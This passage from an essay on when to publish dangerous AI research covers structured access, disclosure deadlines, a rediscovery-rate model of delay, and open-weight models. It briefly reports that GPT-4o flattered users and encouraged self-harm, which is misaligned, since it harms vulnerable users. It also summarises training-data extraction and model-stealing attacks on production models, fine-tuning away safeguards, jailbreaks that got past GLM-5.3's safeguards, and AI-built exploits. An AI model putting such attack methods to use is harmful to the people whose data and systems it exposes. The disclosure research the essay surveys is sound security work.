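Structured access avoids this by letting people use a model without possessing it. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building. The developer needs two kinds of control:

- Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. The developer can vet customers, forbid some uses and watch for violations.
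- Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits or building their own copy. The developer keeps the weights private, for example, and may cap the number of questions a customer can ask, since someone can train an imitation on a model's answers.

OpenAI offered GPT-3 through structured access. It allowed uses such as picking keywords out of a passage, banned spam and judged sensitive cases individually, and it could change these rules later. Shevlane does not count the GPT-2 release as structured access, because OpenAI was only choosing which files to publish. The smaller versions it published first were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news.

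He thinks control need not prevent research. An outside scientist could send the developer a program that examines the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. This partly addresses Zellers's doubt that a restricted service could be both safe and useful, but it works only if the developer agrees to run the program.

### MIRI's policy of silence by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make powerful AI safe, went further in November 2018. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

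MIRI worried that it could not predict what a theoretical insight would lead to. Its executive director, Nate Soares, contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, makes results more reliable but does not make computers faster, so a safety researcher could publish something like it without worry. Probability theory helped people invent programs that recognise pictures. A new theory of safe AI might resemble either one, and it could take years to find out which. Soares therefore favoured caution and "potentially very long delays".

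The policy left room for later publication. Soares wrote that MIRI's findings would eventually have to reach the people who build AI systems. Several of his reasons for the policy had little to do with danger. He thought that half-finished ideas were not much use to outsiders, writing them up took time, and researchers thought more freely in private. He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with people elsewhere studying the same problems.

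Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision to withhold results was useful because it would show the field what happens when a research group does this (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018). But outsiders can't see the withheld results, so they can't judge whether any were dangerous, or whether another group would have put them to good use.

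### When a rival publishes

A developer can restrict access to its own model, but not to other developers' models with similar abilities. Anthropic limits the hacking abilities of its Mythos models to approved users, but in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says that Anthropic then argued in a report that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks. *Media Monitor* also says that open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

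Anthropic's controls still withhold whatever its models can do that GLM-5.3 can't, but they no longer keep anyone from the abilities that both have. If rivals keep catching up, a promise never to release something becomes a delay, and the rivals determine how long it lasts.

Supporters of control can ask governments to restrain everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory safety testing and controls on chip exports but has not called for a ban on open-weight models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight AI models*. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Masnick (2026), in the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that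 makes those models good. A testing law would also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer whose files are already on the internet.

Dangerous work should stay restricted for longer when hardly anyone has a good reason to release it. A company can attract customers by releasing a model that writes excellent software, even if the model is also good at hacking, but it gains nothing by releasing a list of poisons. Urbina and colleagues therefore had a better chance of keeping their details private than a developer has of keeping a general-purpose ability scarce.

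### Who checks the holder

Shevlane acknowledges that structured access gives the developer a lot of power. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that a shared organisation could host models from many developers and decide who may use them. He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power evenly. For example, the police still make the arrests even when everyone can buy handcuffs, and an employee who downloads surveillance software can't make the boss submit to it.

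These are good points against the assumption that openness always helps the weak. They are weaker support for the claim that the holder will behave well, because the outside bodies he describes were proposals. Two years later, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) still raised the questions of how researchers could get fair access to company models and who should monitor misuse. It recommended standard rules for granting access, which would at least let a rejected researcher compare the refusal with other cases.

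The Fable 5 shutdown showed that a government can check a developer, but outsiders then had trouble checking the government. This matters most to people who have reason to fear the state. The Journal of Democracy essay *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* calls open weights the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. Shevlane suggests that a developer could refuse to serve a repressive government, but a developer operating under such a government may have to refuse the activists instead.

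### What each view predicts

The two camps expect different things to happen, so evidence could favour one of them for a particular kind of result.

| What to look at | If immediate publication is right | If lasting control is right |
|---|---|---|
| Who misuses a published result | Mostly people who could have built it themselves | Many people who could not have |
| What defenders do with it | Build protections that soon reduce the harm | Learn about the threat but cannot do much to reduce it |
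| What happens while one developer holds back | Others soon build and release the same thing | Few others build it, or those who do also hold back |
| What outsiders can learn through a controlled service | Too little to build defences or catch the holder's mistakes | Nearly as much as they could from the weights |

Grover's detection scores show that defenders can gain something from a published model, but the team measured accuracy in a laboratory, not whether readers saw less fake news. Counting attacks after a release would not show how many used the released model, because a fraudster who downloaded it may send the same message as one who trained a copy. Investigators would also have to find out where each fraudster got the model.

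## Whether the harm from an AI result can be repaired, and by whom

Project Zero can set a publication date because a software vendor can usually fix the flaw before then. Zellers released Grover partly because he expected researchers to build detectors with it. People who would never release a dangerous model usually think nobody could repair the damage. AI results can cause all these kinds of harm, from a bug that one company fixes in a week to fraud that no company can stop. Much of the disagreement about timing comes from people having different harms in mind.

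### What each side gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider how a publication helps attackers. It does so only if they would not have got the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or hearing it from one another, and if they can use it. To use it, they must notice the paper, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Some papers contain everything needed for an attack, while others are useless without a lot of money and further expertise. Even a defensive paper can help attackers, as with the Grover team's detector.

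The same questions apply to defenders, who may already know about the danger or be unable to act on the paper. A warning is valuable in software, where there are countless hidden flaws and nobody knows which one matters today. It is worth much less when a technology has one obvious misuse that everyone has already thought of. Shevlane and Dafoe then ask three more questions about the defence:

- How many extra people will work on a solution because of the publication?
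- Does an effective solution exist, or is the weakness too deeply built into the system?
- How hard is it to get the solution to everyone who needs it?

Nearly all of these factors favour disclosing software flaws, because vendors can usually write a patch quickly and send it out. Flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so keeping a flaw secret does less to hinder attackers. Drones, which can disrupt an airport or attack an oil plant, are harder to defend against. A drone can approach from many directions and aim at many parts of the plant, and in 2020 nobody had a cheap defence that worked. A paper on better attack drones would have helped attackers and done little for defenders.

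Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often more like the drones. AI automates things people do, so its misuse tends to exploit the way people deal with one another, as with the chief executive's faked voice. Some researchers suggested simply warning the public that more of what they read might be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this would be tiresome for readers, who might also stop believing true reports.

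They tentatively expect publication to make security worse for a significant share of AI results, and more often than in computer security. They also point out that the defender is sometimes a company like Facebook, which doesn't need the paper much because it employs many AI researchers and could probably have made the discovery itself.

### The Goldilocks zone

Publication helps attackers of middling ability the most. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone" because these attackers can use a result but could not have found it themselves. For example, a published voice-cloning model helps a gang of fraudsters with one competent programmer more than it helps an intelligence agency that could have built its own, or a thief who can't install software.

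The width of the zone depends on what the researchers publish. A discovery that only a few of the world's best scientists could have made extends the zone upwards to include very capable attackers, while a ready-to-use tool extends it down to people with hardly any skill. Publishing a method that few could have discovered, together with a ready-to-use model, extends the zone in both directions.

Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging the risk by the most capable attackers alone, when many others have less talent and computing power. Their objection is a good answer to people who say that serious attackers could build the model themselves. Zellers said so about Grover, and he may well have been right about governments.

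They also advise researchers to judge a whole line of work instead of a single paper. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some people objected that its text was too hard to control to use in a disinformation campaign. By the end of that year, Grover and CTRL could both generate text to fit a given headline.

### When someone else will publish anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They think researchers should disregard whether another group may be about to publish the same result and whether earlier papers may already contain most of it, although many researchers would consider these possibilities first.

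This rule matters when laboratories would publish only because they expect others to. Suppose five laboratories can each build a dangerous model, and each would rather keep it private. If each publishes because the other four probably will, the model is released five times, although none of them wanted it released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a different approach, which is to judge a release by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what existing models already pose. It warns that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one, a problem that Shevlane and Dafoe's rule guards against.

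But the rule leads to strange decisions when a researcher's colleagues don't follow it. Following it in November 2019, for example, would have required OpenAI to ignore the larger text models that anyone could already download. The rule suits a conference or funder writing a policy for everyone, but a single researcher who wants to predict the effects of a publication has to take rivals into account.

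This is the weakest premise in the argument. Without it, Shevlane and Dafoe can no longer say that one more paper makes people much less safe, because it adds little harm if rivals are about to publish. But their comparison with software still holds, because defenders have no patch whoever publishes first, so a researcher still can't justify releasing a voice cloner by pointing out how well disclosure works for web browsers.

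### Flaws in one company's service

Some AI results resemble ordinary software flaws. Language models memorise parts of the text they learn from. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to reproduce some of that text. They obtained more than ten thousand passages for $200 in fees, and the output included real email addresses and phone numbers.

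According to the team's web post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, one of the researchers noticed the model behaving oddly on 11 July 2023, and on 31 July the team realised that it was outputting its training data. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited the usual 90 days and published on 28 November. But in early August several other people had noticed the same behaviour, and at least one had posted about it publicly without recognising the text. So anyone could read about the behaviour throughout the embargo, and the team was withholding only the fact that the text was training data.

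OpenAI blocked the requests behind the attack, and SecurityWeek reported that it no longer worked. The researchers thought OpenAI had stopped one method of attack without fixing the weakness, since the text was still stored in the model and another method might extract it. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) confirmed in *Bye Bye Bye* that the first fix was incomplete. They told OpenAI on 24 January 2024 and saw an improved filter by 29 January. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the original study, describes two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples despite the models' safety training.

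OpenAI could make the second repair in five days because it ran the only copies of the model. Nasr and colleagues also extracted memorised text from models whose weights were public, and sent drafts to those developers too. Those developers can train a cleaner model next time, but they can't remove a phone number from the copies that people already have. OpenAI's filter also couldn't help anyone whose details a stranger had already collected.

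In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the complete final layer, the last stage of the model's arithmetic, from two of OpenAI's smaller models for less than $20. They also learned the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI kept secret, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the work in advance. The researchers deleted the data afterwards and left the width out of the paper.

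The team had known of the method since 2020 but saw only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models, according to their post about the work, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They notified the companies in December. Google changed its service after the 90 days, and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. Both restricted features that the attack needed, which made it considerably more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had nothing to repair because it had never offered one of those features. The researchers doubted that anyone could extend the same method to the rest of a model, so the remaining risk was fairly minor.

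A notice period suited both studies because a company could act on the report. OpenAI's motives for acting may have differed, however, because model stealing threatened its own secrets, while the phone numbers ChatGPT revealed belonged to other people. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found a similar pattern in the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Among policies that addressed the matter, 90 per cent accepted reports of model stealing, but only 27 per cent accepted reports of jailbreaks and 17 per cent accepted reports of hallucinations (falsehoods that a model presents as fact). More than a third of the companies had no reporting channel.

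A more charitable explanation for those figures is that a company can restrict one feature but can't guarantee that no prompt will ever make its model misbehave, so it may not want to treat every new example as a flaw. Even so, often nobody is obliged to read a researcher's report of a jailbreak, and a 90-day deadline puts little pressure on a company that doesn't accept the problem as its own.

### Flaws that many models share

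The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and each model may be built into dozens of other companies' products. No single company can then repair the flaw for everyone.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee complained in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) that people reported AI harms in an ad hoc way, and argued that flaws in machine learning differ enough from software vulnerabilities to need their own process. A workshop that year led to a proposal that Shayne Longpre and others published in 2025. The participants wanted standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better ways of sharing what people found, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

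*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Whoever discovers a flaw therefore has to tell each company separately, using forms with anywhere from 7 to 53 fields. Only two of the systems, CERT/CC's and Google's, asked whether the person had already published the flaw or was about to. That is a serious omission, because a developer who doesn't know the publication date can't tell how urgent the repair is.

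FLARE-AI, the tool they built, lets someone send one report to many developers, security agencies and incident databases. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes the company's trial in which laboratories tell each other about serious risks and how to reduce them, although it says nobody yet knows the best practice. Both efforts add to the risk of leaks that CISA warned about, because more companies would know of a flaw before the slowest had acted.

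Even when better reporting reaches the people who might repair a flaw, they may not know how. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* observes that in AI it isn't always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability means. A company may have built its product on another developer's model, which it can't inspect. The product may also depend on one version of that model, so the company may not find it easy to switch to a corrected one.

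Carnegie Mellon's security incident team for AI, fully operational since October 2023, was more optimistic about borrowing from software. Its leaders told a conference that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities" and that existing procedures were mature enough to build on. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) also reports their view that AI's complexity makes its faults harder to diagnose, and that the tools for finding them weren't ready. Cattell and colleagues could agree with most of this. Software's procedures for telling people about a flaw work quite well for AI, but they assume that those people can then remove it, which they often can't.

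### Weights that anyone can download

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model. People download that model more than three million times a month. A website that hosts a model can make it harder to get by taking it down, but existing copies stay in circulation.

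Users can fine-tune away a model's built-in safeguards or switch off a separate filter. Researchers have tried training models to resist tampering, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that people can undo this training by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that users can also weaken safeguards by accident, even when they fine-tune on harmless data.

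The developer therefore has to make the repair before release. One promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. In one, filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

However, one attempt to apply the method to gpt-oss was ineffective, and filtering seems to do little about general tendencies such as abusive language. It is also unclear whether a developer could remove a model's ability to attack computers without damaging its ability to defend them, since both depend on understanding how software breaks. A poison recipe, by contrast, is fairly separate from other knowledge.

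Casper and colleagues also recommend giving people partial access before a full open release, so that the developer can see unexpected uses while it can still change the safeguards or the plan. GPT-2's staged release didn't work this way, because OpenAI published the weights at every step. *Beyond the Binary* adds that a developer should not release a model if it can't do so safely. However, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, so two developers could both accept this principle and make opposite decisions about the same model.

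### Voices and text

The faked voice was Shevlane and Dafoe's best example of a harm that can't be patched, and later studies support it. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that accuracy in many earlier studies was between 60 and 80 per cent, and that people with a background in computing do no better than others.

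Scam calls may be harder still. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance at identifying AI. They listened for pauses, hesitation and emotion, which current systems can increasingly imitate.

These experiments may underestimate how well people can detect voice clones, because the listeners often don't know the speaker. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone might be less convincing to a partner or close friend. That familiarity could help protect families, but a bank clerk who has never met the customer wouldn't have it.

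*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compares recent listeners with those in a 2021 study. Listeners' accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, even though the fakes had become much better. But their accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent, which suggests that people have grown more suspicious of recorded speech in general, a harm Shevlane and Dafoe had worried about. At the recent rate, someone who received 100 calls, one of them fake, would wrongly suspect about 35 genuine callers. The number outside an experiment is presumably lower, since people in a study about fakes are listening for them.

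It isn't clear that training would help. Listeners in the same study improved with practice, but in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake voices without making them better at telling them from real ones. Detection software is very accurate on the voice generators in its training data but often fails on new ones. Combining people with software might catch more fakes, but *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) finds that people and software have overlapping weaknesses.

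The 2019 results on detecting text from GPT-2 and Grover are almost no guide to detecting text from current models, which are far stronger. Detection also matters less for text than it might seem. A shopper who sees forty enthusiastic reviews assumes that forty customers wrote them and is unlikely to run each one through a detector. The website would have to do it, at its own expense, and accept that it would sometimes delete an honest review.

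### Repair by degrees

The terms "patchable" and "unpatchable" are arguably too crude. OpenAI's filter was only a partial patch because it left the memorised text in the model, and people can greatly reduce some harms that have no patch.

The best example is the call-back, a defence against voice cloning. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes a familiar voice as a signal of trust that criminals can now fake. A finance department that calls back on a known number doesn't need to decide whether the first voice was real, so the check would still work if clones became perfect. But each firm has to adopt it, and staff have to follow it even when an angry caller says there is no time. Families would need a similar check, and most don't have one.

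Provenance marks help less. These are labels, often hidden, that record where a recording or picture came from. A company that hosts a voice generator can mark everything it produces, but a criminal can use an open-weight generator instead and skip the marking step, so a recording without a mark may still be fake. Marking genuine recordings would be more useful, but only once most of them carried a mark.

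Filters have the same difficulty. A hosted service can refuse to clone a voice without the speaker's permission, which stops people who don't know of an alternative. But filters work best at a point that attackers can't easily avoid. The patches to DNA-screening software were so useful because DNA suppliers are such a point, and voice cloning has no equivalent.

These measures can also stop less fraud together than their separate effects suggest. Suppose call-backs would stop half of all voice frauds and filters would stop half. If the two worked independently, a quarter of the fraud would remain. But far more could remain, because criminals will use a generator without a filter and ring a firm that doesn't call back.

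The objection is still right that partial repairs are worth having, but they don't give a delay an obvious end. A software researcher can publish once the vendor has sent out the patch, whereas call-backs spread from one firm to the next and never reach everybody. There is also nobody to give 90 days' notice to, because no one can accept it on behalf of everyone who answers a telephone.

| Result | Who could repair it | How fast | What remains |
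|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT recites its training text | OpenAI | First fix by about the end of the 90-day notice, second fix in five days | The memorised text, and anything people had already taken |
| Customers can steal part of a hosted model | Google and OpenAI, each for its own service | About three months | A more expensive version of the attack |
| One jailbreak works on many models | Each developer, and each company that builds on its model | Varies, since no single report reaches everyone | Products whose makers never hear of it, and downloaded copies |
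| An open-weight model has a dangerous ability | The developer, but only before release | No repair after release | Every copy |
| Anyone can clone a voice | Each bank, employer and family, by changing how it checks identity | Gradually, with no common date | Fraud against people without such checks, and distrust of genuine callers |
| Anyone can mass-produce plausible text | Mainly the websites that carry it | Only as fast as detectors keep up with new models | Text that the detectors miss, and honest writing that they flag |

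## How soon others will have the result, and what delay is then worth

When nobody can repair a harm, withholding a result only postpones the damage until somebody else finds the same thing. According to Zellers, Grover was cheap to copy, so withholding it would not have worked for long. The chemists' list of toxic molecules was likely to stay private longer.

### A small model of delay

This model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher has a dangerous result and could publish it today. Attackers who don't have it yet rediscover it at a rate of r per month. If r is 0.05, they have about a 5 per cent chance of finding it in any month. Once they have it, from the paper or their own work, they cause harm H per month until someone repairs the weakness.

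If the researcher publishes now, the harm starts now. If the researcher waits T months, the harm starts when attackers rediscover the result or when the paper comes out, whichever is sooner. The chance that they still haven't found it after T months is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. Adding up that chance over the whole wait gives the average number of attack-free months, so the delay saves

H(1 − e^(−rT))/r

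The saving cannot exceed H/r, because attackers take 1/r months on average to find the result themselves. If r is 0.5, even a ten-year embargo would delay them by only two months on average.

Withholding also has a cost, say c per month in lost benefits and slower defence. Waiting a little longer pays as long as H × e^(−rT) is greater than c. The two are equal when

T = ln(H/c)/r

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the harm is ten times the cost, ln(H/c) is about 2.3, which gives these results:

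| Rediscovery rate, r | Best delay | Attack-free months gained | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per month | 46 months | 18 | 134c |
| 0.5 per month | 4.6 months | 1.8 | 13c |

In both cases the researcher publishes when there is a 90 per cent chance that attackers already have the result. When the harm attackers could do is ten times the loss from delay, a 10 per cent chance of preventing that harm is just enough to justify waiting.

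The best delay depends much more on r than on H. Raising the harm from ten times the cost to a hundred times would only double the best delay, whereas a tenfold rise in r cuts it to a tenth. People who argue about how long to withhold a result should therefore probably spend less time on how bad the harm would be and more on how soon others will have the result.

Guessing r wrongly can lead to a much worse outcome. A researcher who waits 46 months when r is really 0.5 is 26c worse off than one who publishes at once. A researcher who waits only 4.6 months when r is really 0.05 gains 37c, but would have gained 134c by waiting 46 months.

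The two views that reject delay are each right in an extreme case. The researcher should publish immediately if H is smaller than c, and should never publish if H is larger than c and nobody else will ever find the result.

### When a patch is coming

Now suppose a patch arrives in month D and ends the harm at once. Waiting beyond D gains nothing, so the best delay is the shorter of D and ln(H/c)/r. If H is still ten times c, a patch due in 12 months is worth waiting for when r is 0.05. When r is 0.5, the researcher should publish after 4.6 months, more than seven months before the patch arrives.

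But D can change, because a vendor may work faster under a deadline. Suppose a vendor would take 12 months without a deadline, and three months if it met a three-month deadline. The next table ignores c and gives the average number of months in which attackers could use the flaw.

| What happens | r = 0.05 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher waits for the patch, which comes in month 12 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
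| The vendor meets the deadline, with a patch in month 3 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| The vendor misses it, so the details come out in month 3 and the patch in month 12 | 9.2 | 10.4 |

When rediscovery is slow, a missed deadline triples the exposure, so setting one makes sense only if the vendor has at least a 69 per cent chance of meeting it. When rediscovery is fast, a 5 per cent chance is enough, because attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Vendors met more than 95 per cent of Project Zero's deadlines up to 2025, which would justify a deadline in either case. That record is a weaker guide to 30-day deadlines, which are harder to meet.

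*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how a vendor responds to the timing of disclosure. A social planner, such as CERT/CC, chooses how long to wait before publishing a vulnerability, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Left alone, the vendor typically takes longer than would be best for society, so the planner shortens the wait to get a patch sooner.

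The small model above assumes a patch date, except in one example, whereas Arora and colleagues derive the date from the vendor's incentives. Their model better explains why a deadline can work better than waiting for a fix, but it applies only where a vendor can make the repair.

Another formal model, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, adds users who decide whether an update is worth the trouble of installing. In it, disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only if hackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. When searching is easy, r is high, so the two approaches lead to similar conclusions.

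Both tables assume, too optimistically, that the harm stops when the patch arrives. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 test of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model used Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users to build working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A patch can therefore reveal the flaw to attackers in month D, and the harm then continues until users install the patch.

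### When each rule comes out best

Condition-based delay works best when rediscovery is slow and the countermeasure will arrive fairly soon without public pressure. The Paraphrase Project fit this case because the people who could fix the screening software were already working on it. A fixed deadline works best when the threat of publication speeds up the fix, or when attackers will probably find the flaw during the wait anyway.

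Staged release is most useful when nobody knows H. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to do no harm or to do 10c of harm a month, and r is 0.05. The average harm is 5c a month, so the formula gives a delay of 32 months. If the model turns out to be harmless, that delay will have wasted 32c. A limited release that showed in two months whether the model was harmful would avoid nearly all of that waste, and the researcher could keep withholding the full model if it was dangerous. But the limited release has to provide that information without helping others catch up. A full-size copy of GPT-2 appeared about six months after OpenAI published the paper and the smallest version.

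If a harm can't be patched, the formula has no D, so only the time until others have the result limits how long a delay is sensible.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is the number of attackers. The model assumes that one rediscovery is as harmful as publication, but a criminal gang that finds a software flaw will usually keep it to itself. Suppose the gang would do harm worth 6c a month, and everyone with the details would do 10c. Each further month of secrecy then prevents at least 4c of harm, for a loss of only c, so the researcher should keep waiting for a patch however quickly the gang found the flaw. The argument that somebody probably has the result already is therefore a weaker reason to publish than it sounds, though it is much stronger if the other discoverer is a rival who posts a model's weights for everyone to download.

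The model also treats H as constant, but H may fall during the wait as people prepare, as when a bank stops accepting voices as proof of identity. The researcher can reduce c by telling selected defenders early, though each extra person makes a leak more likely. The people who bear H are often different from those who bear c, so adding the two hides a dispute about fairness.

Finally, r may change during the wait. The best evidence on this comes from two 2017 studies of software flaws, which reached very different estimates.

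### Two estimates from 2017

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) uses records of more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. The study included only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, where it also included those of medium severity. Overall, 12.7 per cent of the flaws were rediscovered, meaning that two parties had independently reported the same flaw.

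The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome (195 of 1,798 flaws), 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android (77 of 352). Only two of the 57 OpenSSL flaws had a second discoverer. These figures come from a corrected version of the study. The first version had counted some automatic reports from Google's own testing software and repeat reports from the same person, and removing them lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

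More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Roughly 6 or 7 per cent of Chrome flaws and 13 per cent of Android flaws therefore had a second discoverer in the first month, so r started above 0.05 and then fell. Some of the fall is probably an artefact, since nobody reports a flaw after the vendor has announced it. But some flaws are also easier to find, and researchers using similar tools will tend to find those at about the same time. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years, and then two teams found it within days of each other.

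When r falls over time, the first weeks of an embargo are the riskiest. A flaw that no one else finds in those weeks may be one that few people can find, so waiting longer for its patch is safer than it would be if r were constant.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws with no public patch), gathered between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a given stock of such flaws within a year. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years. A quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

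The RAND estimate depends heavily on the period. CyberScoop reports it as 0.87 per cent after 90 days and 40 per cent after 14 years. If 5.7 per cent a year is right, r is about 0.005 per month, and with H at ten times c the formula gives a recommended delay of 39 years, longer than most programs stay in use.

Herr and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the studies to differences in data and method. Their study covered popular products whose makers often pay for reports of flaws. Many people were therefore searching the same code. RAND studied flaws that skilled specialists had found and kept for use in attacks, and these specialists may prefer flaws that others are unlikely to notice.

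Neither study could count discoveries that attackers kept secret. Hanno Böck makes this objection to RAND's figure on his blog, arguing that the researchers would have needed every other group's secret collection to know how many of the flaws outsiders had found. RAND's 5.7 per cent is therefore better read as a minimum for the flaws it studied.

The figures in *Taking Stock* are also hard to apply to attackers, because many of the second discoverers were friendly researchers or Google itself, and there may be more or fewer attackers looking at the same code. *Taking Stock* gives one small piece of evidence about attackers. After a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, it emerged that someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws. That is 20 per cent, but nobody outside the agency knows whether those five were typical of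 the flaws it held.

### Rediscovery in 2026

In the period those studies cover, people did most of the searching, usually with automated testing tools. AI models have since made searching much easier. Silvanovich writes that a flaw reported now poses a much higher immediate risk to users than one reported last year, which is one argument for Project Zero's shorter deadlines. Anthropic reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, and says that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

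Neither organisation gives a number, and nobody appears to have published a measured collision rate for 2026. Both see many flaws and are well placed to notice duplicates, so their agreement is some evidence that r has risen. But r could have doubled or risen twentyfold, and the right deadline would be very different in each case.

Other evidence suggests a rise in independent rediscovery. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) says Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000. With that many searches in important software, it seems almost certain that some of the same flaws were found more than once. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find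 many of the same flaws without Mythos. In December Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, though they did not name the algorithms.

The laboratories could measure r fairly easily. Two of them could compare the flaws they had found in projects both had searched, and publish the share that both had found without revealing any details. If they also recorded when each laboratory found each flaw, they could estimate a monthly rate. The estimate would leave out flaws found by criminals, but it would still be a better basis for a deadline than guesswork.

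### How far open-weight models trail

For an AI model's abilities, the rediscovery that matters is usually a rival's release of a similarly capable model that anyone can download. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai then released the weights, so Anthropic's restriction kept such abilities from the public for somewhat less than five months.

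The gap between the two models depends on the test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports scores of 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in this conclusion, so independent measurements are useful.

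*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, combines results from several tests into one index. On that index, GLM-5.3 is about level with the best closed models from six or seven months before August, which means those of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The two findings are compatible if Z.ai's special training let GLM-5.3 catch up at exploits before everything else. SC Media does report that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

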